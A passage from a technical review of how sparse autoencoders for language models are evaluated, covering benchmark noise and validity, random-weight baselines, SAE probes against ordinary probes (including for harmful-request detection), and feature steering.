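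Matryoshka SAEs also did best on absorption, which gave them the lead on five of the eight measures at an L0 between 40 and 200. Above 200, they were often no better than the other designs. ReLU SAEs did worse than the other designs on five measures, but those with an L0 above 200 had the highest one-latent probing scores.

A comparison at a single L0 can therefore give a correct result that does not hold at other L0s. For example, a team comparing Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs with one-latent probes would probably prefer Matryoshka at an L0 of 80 and ReLU at an L0 of 320.

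Karvonen and colleagues ask developers to train several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, along with baselines trained in the same way. Many of their benchmark scores correlate strongly with sparsity, so a new design might score higher only because its L0 is different. A lead that persists at several sparsities is also less likely to be noise.

The ranking also depends on dictionary width and the language model. As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs showed no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, which the team attributes to the model being too small to represent concepts such as professions strongly enough for the test to work well.

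No L0 was best for every measure, and the team suggested 50 to 150 as a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated the best L0 for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B at 200 to 250. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the compromise takes account of interpretability, which favours sparse codes, and the later estimate does not. But a sweep that ends at 200 would stop just where probing may work best, so developers who care about probing should extend it to at least 300 or 400 to see whether the scores have started to fall.

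### Running the same test again

David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). One of the six, sae-probes, is a newer version of sparse probing, added to the suite after the original SAEBench paper. It uses 113 datasets, compared with five in the older test by Chanin's count, and sets each probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation.

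The audit's simplest check was to run every test five times, with different random seeds, on one public dictionary, a JumpReLU SAE with 65,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionary never changed, so any variation in its scores came from the tests.

From this variation, Chanin calculated the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can reliably detect. If a score has a standard deviation of *s* between runs, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. For 95% confidence one would normally multiply this by 1.96, but five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so the audit uses 2.78:

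$$\Delta^{*} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The table's SCR and TPP thresholds come from applying this formula to the audit's standard deviations for 20 latents, the number SAEBench uses in its main results.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes accuracy, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes accuracy, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
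| Older sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Older sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | about 0.03 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | about 0.06 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. RAVEL's average score is very steady, but the cause and isolation scores behind it had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, so they must have moved in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. Two SAEs compared on the cause score alone would have to differ by at least 0.075 for the difference to be reliable.

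### Is a one-point lead real?

Suppose dictionary A scores 0.773 and dictionary B scores 0.763, with one run each. On one-latent sae-probes, A's lead of 0.010 is more than twice the 0.004 needed, so noise in the test is unlikely to explain it. On the older one-latent test, the lead is less than a third of the 0.035 needed, and B could easily come out ahead on a second run.

Averaging over more runs makes smaller differences detectable. By the audit's general formula, the threshold falls to about 2.3*s* with three runs per dictionary and 1.5*s* with five. (The audit gives 1.6*s* and 1.0*s*, which do not follow from its formula and are too low.) On the older one-latent test, five runs per dictionary would lower the threshold to 0.013, which is still more than A's lead. The team would need eight runs per dictionary to get it below 0.010.

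These thresholds are only a guide for other dictionaries. On a narrower dictionary for the same layer, with 16,000 latents, the older one-latent test had a standard deviation of 0.004, which would give a threshold of 0.016. The test of complaints among customer emails is not part of SAEBench, so the team would have to measure its noise by rerunning it. A's lead of one point would exceed the threshold if the standard deviation were 0.002, which would give a threshold of 0.008, but not if it were 0.004.

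A lead that passes shows that dictionary A scores higher than dictionary B, but not that A's design is better, because retraining the same design would produce a different dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained from five random starts, also on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one configuration, the standard deviation across starts was 0.004 for one-latent sae-probes accuracy and 0.009 for RAVEL, compared with about 0.001 for each when Chanin reran the tests on a fixed SAE.

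If that spread is typical, a team that trains each design once would need a lead of about 0.016 on one-latent sae-probes to conclude that one design beats another. If dictionary A led by 0.010, the team would have good reason to use it but only weak reason to adopt its design. The five SAEs were each trained on only 50 million tokens, and longer training might change the spread.

### Scores that fall as training proceeds

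The audit's next check was based on the assumption that a good measure of quality should rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with *k* set to 50 and 100, for 1.5 billion tokens and scored each one at 28 points during training. Scores rose on automated interpretability, RAVEL and both versions of sparse probing.

During training, TPP rose for all four SAEs when the test removed up to 10 latents, and fell for all four when it removed 50 or more. With 10 latents removed, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. With 50 or more removed, SCR fell for the Matryoshka SAEs too. A developer who relied on these scores might conclude that it is best to stop training an SAE early.

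The assumption behind this check could be wrong for these SAEs. If the best L0 for this layer is above 200, all four SAEs were too sparse, and training can cause an overly sparse SAE to mix features. But RAVEL and the probing scores rose, which would be hard to explain if the SAEs had become worse overall.

Chanin also compared the differences between the four SAEs' scores with the jitter in each score from one snapshot to the next. For reconstruction error, the differences were 14 times as large as the jitter. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes, 4.2 for the older one-latent test, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. These SAEs differed greatly in design and sparsity, so a metric with a ratio below 2 is unlikely to separate SAEs that are nearly alike.

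Developers often have to choose between SAEs that are nearly alike, for example when tuning one setting of a design. To test how well scores guide this choice, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested prefixes each training step used, and trained each version from three random starts. On nine of the 34 scores in the audit, a different version scored best for each start. These nine included older one-latent probing, SCR with 10 latents, and TPP with 10 and 20 latents.

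If the winners were picked at random from four versions, three starts would give three different winners 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores. A count of nine could therefore occur even if the scores were useless for distinguishing the versions, but it is not evidence that they are worse than chance.

On the older one-latent test, the choice of version accounted for only 5% of the variation in scores, while differences between random starts accounted for 71% and changes between snapshots for the rest. Only seven of the 34 scores showed a clear difference between versions: four core measures (mostly of reconstruction), sae-probes with one and five latents, and RAVEL. The versions may have been about equally good at most tasks, leaving little difference to measure. Either way, if a developer trained each version once and picked the one that scored highest on one of the weaker tests,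 the choice would depend mostly on luck in the random starts.

### Checking the scores against known features

Even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing, so Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with 16,384 known features. The audit scored 35 SAEs, from five designs at seven L0 values each, and tested whether the SAEs with the best benchmark scores also had the directions that best matched the true features. The table gives the rank correlation between benchmark score and feature match, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

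| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one feature (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, although its scores bunched near the top. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single features, while the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

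SCR with 10 latents ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, despite its decent result in the table. Its correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their sizes varied. Each variation used only five trained SAEs, so the exact values are unreliable. TPP had its best correlation at 500 latents, but its score at that setting fell during training on Gemma. Chanin recommends that developers stop using either test to judge SAEs.

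RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so the audit could not check them this way, but it did test them on deliberately broken dictionaries. Chanin shuffled the dictionary of a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent kept its encoder but got another latent's direction. Another version was entirely random, with its threshold set to give about the same L0 of 125.

| Test (reduced version) | Original | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
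|---|---|---|---|
| Older sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the dictionary made no difference to probing or interpretability scores, because both tests use only the encoder's output. A probing score is therefore evidence about when latents are active, but not about whether the directions attached to them are useful. A team that wants to steer a model with those directions needs a test such as RAVEL. Guessing would give a probing accuracy of 50%, but latents from the random SAE reached 74%, so an SAE that scored 75% on this test would be barely better than the random one.

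### What remains of the SAEBench rankings

Matryoshka SAEs led on five measures, two of which are SCR and TPP. A third is the older version of sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues themselves found that scores on it fell within a narrow range, so the lead there may be too small for the test to detect. The remaining two are absorption, which Chanin did not audit, and RAVEL.

Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption, a large lead that noise is unlikely to explain. They also recovered the most features on SynthSAEBench. So the case for them at moderate L0 is still fairly good, but fewer tests support it than the original count of five suggests. The evidence for preferring a high L0 is stronger for RAVEL than for TPP.

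Developers of new benchmarks sometimes try to match SAEBench's scores, which can reproduce its weaknesses. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores SAEs by how differently their latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories, without a language model as judge. Across 48 SAEs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with SAEBench's interpretability scores. The team then subtracted a penalty for dense codes and tuned the penalty's weight to increase the correlation, which rose to 0.71. An SAE can therefore gain points just by having a lower L0, so the penalised score is unsuitable for comparing SAEs of unequal sparsity.

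### Trained SAEs against partly random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores if it is not allowed to learn some of its parts. They trained three restricted versions of each design:

- In the frozen decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
- In the soft-frozen version, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
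- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the thresholds and the dictionary directions learn.

If the benchmarks reward learned features, ordinary SAEs should easily beat all three restricted versions. The team trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 500 million tokens per SAE and identical settings. The table gives their results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds. For each restricted version, the table uses the type of random start from the team's main comparisons.

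| Version | Variance explained | One-latent probing | Five-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline in the table came close to fully trained SAEs on both probing and RAVEL. The paper's summary states that the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL, but those scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder version, which came close on probing, scored only 0.554 on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen version, which matched on RAVEL, was six points behind on probing.

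Across the three layers, two designs and all the restricted versions, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30. The remaining downstream comparisons do not show equal performance, because the scores vary too much to detect anything but large gaps with three seeds. The ordinary SAE's RAVEL score in the table, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.049.

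On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52 on RAVEL. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would get no credit for cause and full credit for isolation. The scores on that layer may therefore be close only because none of the SAEs could make the edits.

The two decoder baselines are only partly random, because their encoders learn freely. The audit found, by shuffling a dictionary, that probing and interpretability scores depend only on the encoder, so an SAE can score well on both even if its decoder directions are useless. The frozen-encoder baseline is a harder test of these two metrics, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, whereas the ordinary and soft-frozen SAEs averaged 0.90 and 0.88.

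The soft-frozen directions are not purely random either, because they still have a lot of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 random starting points, but a direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly.

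The team's follow-up limits this objection. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-latent probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637. Directions that had barely moved from random ones thus supported edits almost as well as ordinary ones. The RAVEL score was much lower with completely fixed directions, so a small amount of learning appears to raise it considerably.

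Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the paper. Chanin cites it as complementary work. The audit's fully random SAE did far worse than a trained one on RAVEL and clearly worse on probing, which is compatible with Korznikov's results because each of Korznikov's baselines learned at least half of its parts. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that developers of a new design train all three baselines on the same data, use several seeds, and look at the gap on each measure separately.

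In the customer email example, this would mean training a version of dictionary A with a frozen encoder. If that version identified 90% of the complaints correctly, little of A's 91% would be due to what its encoder had learned, regardless of how A compared with B.

### SAEs trained on a random language model

Another control uses a language model with random weights, which has no learned concepts to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this on Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, SAEs for the random and trained models had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores. A random network still passes on information about which word it is processing, and a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe.

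Karvonen and colleagues ran a smaller version of this control on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model did much better than SAEs for the random model on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on interpretability. SAEs for the random model scored higher on TPP, but the team cautioned against giving this result much weight because probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy. Without an SAE, probes reached 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so part of the gap in sparse probing comes from the language models rather than the SAEs.

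Reproducibility may better distinguish a trained model from a random one. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different random starts and counted how many directions reappeared. A large share reappeared for a trained GPT-2, but the share was far smaller for a random GPT-2, even though its latents could still get high interpretability scores.

Even this check needs a random baseline, because two unrelated dictionaries with thousands of directions will contain some similar pairs by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is within 1.5% of the level for random ones. The most reproducible dictionary is also not always the best. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ReLU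 SAEs had almost no unstable directions but explained much less variance than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

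## Dictionary features against ordinary probes on prediction tasks

A dictionary that classifies text better than other dictionaries may still be the wrong choice. Someone who wants to pick out complaints among customer emails can train an ordinary probe on the language model's raw activations, which include the information that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out.

Researchers had reason to expect SAEs to help. If a few latents match the concept, a probe limited to those latents is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. This should matter most when labels are scarce or unreliable, or when the test data differ from the training data.

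### A test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks include recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and places in Manhattan. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where ordinary probes did best, and JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection.

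Both kinds of probe read the activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, the team selected 16 or 128 latents using SAEBench's method, then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They tried five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They tried ten settings of each method and measured AUROC on held-out texts.

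The team chose the probe with the best validation score and reported its test score, because reporting the best test score among this many probes would favour whichever side had more of them. They did this once with only the ordinary probes and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores shows how much the SAE probes add to the ordinary ones.

Adding a probe to the candidates can lower the final test score, because the probe with the best validation score may not have the best test score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.88 on the test set, while logistic regression scores 0.90 and 0.89. The procedure picks the SAE probe, and the test score is 0.01 lower than it would have been with logistic regression.

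With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The pool contained several SAE probes, which gave them more chances to do well in validation by luck and may have hurt their test results. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best ordinary probe when the team compared the two directly. The team had also used test scores to decide which SAEs and probe sizes to include, which would slightly favour the SAEs. SAE probes gave no significant gain on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs either.

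### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Setting | What the team changed | How they compared probes | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best probe on validation data | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | Best probe on validation data | No meaningful average gain |
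| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered or translated, on 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

In the last two settings, the team did not use validation scores to choose a probe, because the validation data had the same faulty labels as the training data or lacked the shift found in the test data. In the first three settings, SAE probes came out ahead on up to 40 datasets. With very few training examples, this was mostly because several probes had perfect validation scores and the team broke ties in favour of SAEs.

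One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, failed on shifted data because it detected the English words rather than the concept. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English text, and the shifted test set was in French. The latent's AUROC was almost 1 in English and 0.64 in French, and the team found that it did not activate at all on the French phrase.

The team also asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance, so that they could drop the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task, far too little to make up for the loss from changing the language. The ranking was also unreliable, since the latent ranked last, described as responding to laboratory equipment, had the highest French score of the eight.

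SAEs did better with faulty labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, 25% of the labels differed from the majority classification by three language models. On those sentences, a single latent matched the majority classification most often, followed by a 128-latent probe and then logistic regression on raw activations. A one-latent probe may be too simple to learn a dataset's mistakes. But logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, so finding the problem did not require an SAE.

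### How a better baseline reduced the SAE advantage

A probe that reads only the last token can miss evidence from earlier in the text. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones when the SAE probes pooled tokens by taking each latent's highest value across the text. Their ordinary probe took the highest value of each raw activation entry, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly. Single entries usually have no clear meaning, so their maximum is hard to use.

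Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t w_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*. The vector *q* determines how much weight each token gets, and *v* determines what the probe measures at that token. The probe learns both vectors from the labels. In a long email, it can give most of the weight to one angry sentence.

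The team tested pooling on a random sample of 60 datasets, with 128 latents per SAE probe:

- When both sides read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets.
- When the SAE probes used the whole text but the ordinary probes still read one token, SAE probes won on 19.6%.
- When both sides could use the whole text, SAE probes won on 8.7%.

For example, in recognising places in Manhattan, the best SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.780 for the last-token probe and 0.872 for the attention-pooled probe. Without the attention-pooled probe, this dataset would have counted as a success for SAEs.

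The win rates correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, which suggests that the team left some of the 60 out of the count. The drop from nine wins to four supports using strong baselines, but the sample is too small to estimate how often SAEs help with pooled text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reported that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

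### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on detecting harmful intent in user requests, a task with a direct safety use. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but only asked for something like a word count.

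The probes were trained on 4,046 examples. The main test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two kinds of harmless request that were absent from training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on this test. SAE probes using a single latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, they fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but did distinctly worse on the main test.

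Smith and colleagues checked whether the comparison was unfair to SAEs. The original SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes could use every direction in the reconstruction, but they too did worse on the new examples than probes on the raw activations. The limit on the number of latents therefore cannot explain the whole gap, and the SAE seems to have lost some relevant information.

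The experiment favoured the ordinary probes in one respect. Smith and colleagues had used SAEs to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and had removed them. Without this cleaning, the ordinary probes might have relied on those differences and done worse on new data. The team acknowledged this, but thought they could have found the differences without SAEs.

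The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and other groups' negative findings. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing does not test how well an SAE decomposes activations. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. He thought a fairer test would be to have a person exclude latents that represent an irrelevant concept, such as gender in a classifier for professions.

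Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that he would have accepted a small deficit, but that a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The result is strong evidence against using these SAEs to detect harmful intent, but weaker evidence about which of two dictionaries is better. If Marks is right, a better dictionary need not score higher on this kind of test.

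### Results in favour of SAEs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the main positive result for classification in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They used Gemma Scope SAEs with an L0 near 100 on three versions of Gemma 2, for tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. For each text, they summed each latent's values over all tokens and replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these binary values for all the latents.

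On toxic text in several languages, probes on the full code had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on the last token's raw activation. Probes on a few latents, chosen by differences in their mean values, scored 0.75 to 0.80. However, when Gallifant and colleagues averaged over layers and over transfers between languages, the few-latent probes had a higher mean score than the full-code probes and varied less. The full-code probes had the best peak results, so the preferred method depends partly on whether one compares peaks or averages.

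SAEs also did well where there were no labels to train a probe. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, matched items between systems that use different notations, such as the same theorem written for two proof checkers. They averaged the SAE codes of each item's tokens, gave more weight to latents that were active on few items, and chose the candidate with the most similar code. With Gemma 2 9B, this method beat raw activations from the same text and token positions on all 12 tasks.

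The largest gain was in matching Lean theorems with Metamath theorems. The score in the next table is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so it is 1 if the correct match always comes first.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.210 |
| SAE codes, unweighted | 0.095 |
| Random dictionary, weighted by rarity | 0.146 |
| Matching the text itself | 0.615 |
| SAE codes, weighted by rarity | 0.661 |

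The gain depended on both the learned dictionary and the weighting. Unweighted SAE codes did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons across the tasks. Yang and colleagues tried a similar weighting on the raw activations, but this did worse than the SAE method on most tasks. On this pair of proof checkers, the SAE was only slightly better than comparing the text without a language model. A specialised retrieval model of similar size to Gemma did better on several tasks, mainly in formal mathematics.

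### Why the classification studies disagree

Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both used Gemma Scope SAEs and logistic regression, but their tests differed in many other ways.

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read by SAE probes | All, summed | Last token, or the maximum over all |
| Tokens read by ordinary probes | Last token | Last token, or all with learned weights |
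| Latents used | The whole dictionary | 16 or 128 |
| Latent values | Reduced to 0 or 1 | Unchanged, except in one test |
| Tasks | Mostly safety-related | 113 varied tasks |
| Score | F1 | AUROC |

Pooling is the most obvious possible explanation, because the SAE probes in the first study used the whole text and the raw-activation probes used one token. The second study showed that correcting this imbalance can remove more than half of the SAE wins, but it tested this only on its own tasks.

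Reducing values to 0 or 1 is a less likely explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues tried it with the same cutoff of 1, and their SAE probes got worse. But they applied the cutoff to each latent's maximum, whereas Gallifant and colleagues applied it to the sum. For example, a latent with a value of 0.3 on each of four tokens becomes 1 when the cutoff is applied to its sum (1.2), but 0 when it is applied to its maximum (0.3).

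Summing can also add information about length, because longer texts have more tokens to push a total past the cutoff. If toxic messages tend to be shorter than others, a classifier could use this difference. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated the classes in three news datasets with an AUROC of about 0.99, apparently by text length. It is unknown whether length contributed to the positive result.

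The most informative test would compare the summed 0-or-1 codes with an attention-pooled probe on the safety tasks, but neither team ran it. No one has tested the effect of using the whole dictionary instead of 128 latents against that baseline either. Because both teams examined pooling, Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise concluded in their survey that it alone cannot explain the disagreement. They recommended varying one of the other choices at a time while keeping the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort fixed.

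### SAE probes as monitors

Developers can run a probe continuously to flag harmful requests or false answers. Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey describes HalluSAE and RAGLens, two 2026 systems that use SAE latents to predict hallucinations. RAGLens was built for models that answer from retrieved documents, and its evaluation included two sizes of Llama 2.

An SAE is unlikely to save computation for a single monitor. A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B takes 3,584 multiplications, one for each entry of the activation. Computing one JumpReLU latent takes the same number, so a 16-latent probe takes about 16 times as many. Running an entire encoder with 16,384 latents takes about 59 million multiplications per token, which adds less than 1% to the work of running the language model. With TopK, even a small probe needs the full encoder, because a latent's value depends on how it ranks against all the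 others.

If an organisation already encodes every token for another purpose, a new 16-latent monitor needs only 16 more multiplications, compared with 3,584 for a new linear probe. It would take thousands of these monitors for the multiplications saved to offset those used by the encoder.

Monitoring with a smaller model could save more compute. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features from Gemma 2 2B predicted whether the 9B chat model would answer a question correctly nearly as well as features from the 9B model itself. Such predictions could help someone decide whether to run the larger model at all. However, the saving would come from using the smaller model, and a pooled probe on its raw activations might provide the same benefit without an SAE.

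### A closely matched pair of dictionaries

Two dictionaries usually differ less from each other than an SAE differs from an ordinary probe, so comparing them requires tighter control. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEBench's dictionaries and probes that each used 16 latents. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

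*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) is a good example of how to match dictionaries. It introduced a training loss that penalises an SAE when linear probes make different predictions from its reconstructions than from the original activations. To test whether this loss improves sparse probing, the study compared an SAE trained with it to an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M. Both had 16,384 latents and trained on 25 million tokens, and their L0 and reconstruction error were almost equal. This is the pair from the discussion of A's one-point lead.

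The study ran probes of one, two and five latents on 113 tasks, with ten random seeds for each. It grouped the tasks into 60 families so that similar tasks would not count as independent evidence. The new design showed no gain at any probe size. With five latents, the ordinary SAE's AUROC was about 0.004 higher, and it was ahead with all ten seeds. The new design still scored higher in 29 of the 60 families, so a team that tested only a few tasks could easily have concluded the opposite.

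Probes on the full codes and on the full reconstructions showed almost no difference between the dictionaries. The two SAEs therefore kept about the same amount of usable information, and the small gap in sparse-probing scores came from how well a few latents captured it. Without the full probes, a reader could mistake a low sparse-probing score for a loss of information.

The study repeated the probing with ten seeds but did not retrain the SAEs, and retraining an SAE of the same design can change its probing scores by about as much as this gap. The result is therefore good evidence about these two dictionaries, but weak evidence that the new loss harms sparse probing in general. The study also tried to match a pair of JumpReLU SAEs, but their L0 ranged from 35.6 to 38.6, outside the preset range of 30.4 to 33.6, so it drew no conclusion from them.

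A probing test is still useful when two dictionaries match exactly on L0 and reconstruction error. The same paper proves that two reconstructions can be equal on both measures while the first preserves one prediction task better and the second preserves another better.

### What else must be equal

In the customer email example, several choices in the probing test could favour dictionary A or B even if the team has matched their L0.

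**Labels and latent selection.** Both dictionaries should get the same labelled emails, including any that the team uses to select latents. Selection must not use the test emails, because a large dictionary offers many chances for a latent to match the labels by luck. If 16,384 latents had random values unrelated to complaints, about 35 of them would perfectly separate six complaints from six other emails by chance. With a million latents, over 2,000 would. Real latents are often zero, which makes such matches rarer, but a wider dictionary still has more chances to produce them.

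If dictionary A's probe reads 20 latents and dictionary B's reads five, A may score higher only because its probe is larger. The team should test both dictionaries at the same probe sizes, preferably several, since one may capture the concept in a single latent and the other in a group of five. A probe on the full code instead measures how well all the latents together predict the concept, and a wider dictionary gives that probe more weights to fit.

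**Regularisation.** Penalties on a probe's weights depend on the scale of the latents. If A's latents are twice as large as B's, A's probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, which cuts an L2 penalty to a quarter. Using the same penalty strength for both would favour A. The team can rescale the latents using the training data, or tune the penalty strength separately for each dictionary, trying the same number of values for each.

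**Pooling.** The probes on both dictionaries should read the same tokens and combine them in the same way. If the best method differs between the dictionaries, the team can try the same set of methods on both and use validation data to choose one for each. Any ordinary probe in the comparison should have access to the same tokens.

AUROC needs no cutoff between complaints and other emails, but accuracy and F1 do. The team should use validation data to set both this cutoff and the threshold that decides which latents are active in a BatchTopK dictionary, before looking at the test set. If the team adjusts either one after seeing A's test errors, A's test score will tend to overstate how well it performs on new emails.

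## Dictionary features for steering and targeted edits

A sparse probe uses only the encoder's output, but steering uses the dictionary directions. Suppose the team with dictionaries A and B now wants an assistant to answer complaints more politely. The team has to find a latent for politeness, decide how to edit it, and check what else changes. How it does each step can affect the score as much as the dictionary does.

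### Four ways to edit a latent

Let *z* be an input's code before the edit and *z*′ its code after. The table shows the usual edits to a latent, first on a token where its value is 3 and then on a token where it is inactive.

| Edit | New value, starting from 3 | New value, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Scale by 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Clamp at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0 |

Adding and clamping can introduce a concept that was absent. Scaling and zeroing work only where the latent is already active, so they suit strengthening or removing a concept. Clamping requires the encoder because the size of the change depends on the latent's current value, whereas adding a fixed multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, such as twice the direction, does not.

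### Keeping reconstruction error out of the edit

An obvious way to apply an edit is to decode *z*′ and substitute the result for the original activation. This also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Let *D* be the decoder matrix, *b* its offset and *e* the reconstruction error. The original activation is then

$$x = b + Dz + e$$

and replacing it with the decoded code changes it by

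$$(b + Dz') - x = D(z' - z) - e$$

The first term is the intended edit and the second is the loss of the error. Even a null edit, with *z*′ equal to *z*, changes the activation by −*e*. The remedy is to add the error back after decoding:

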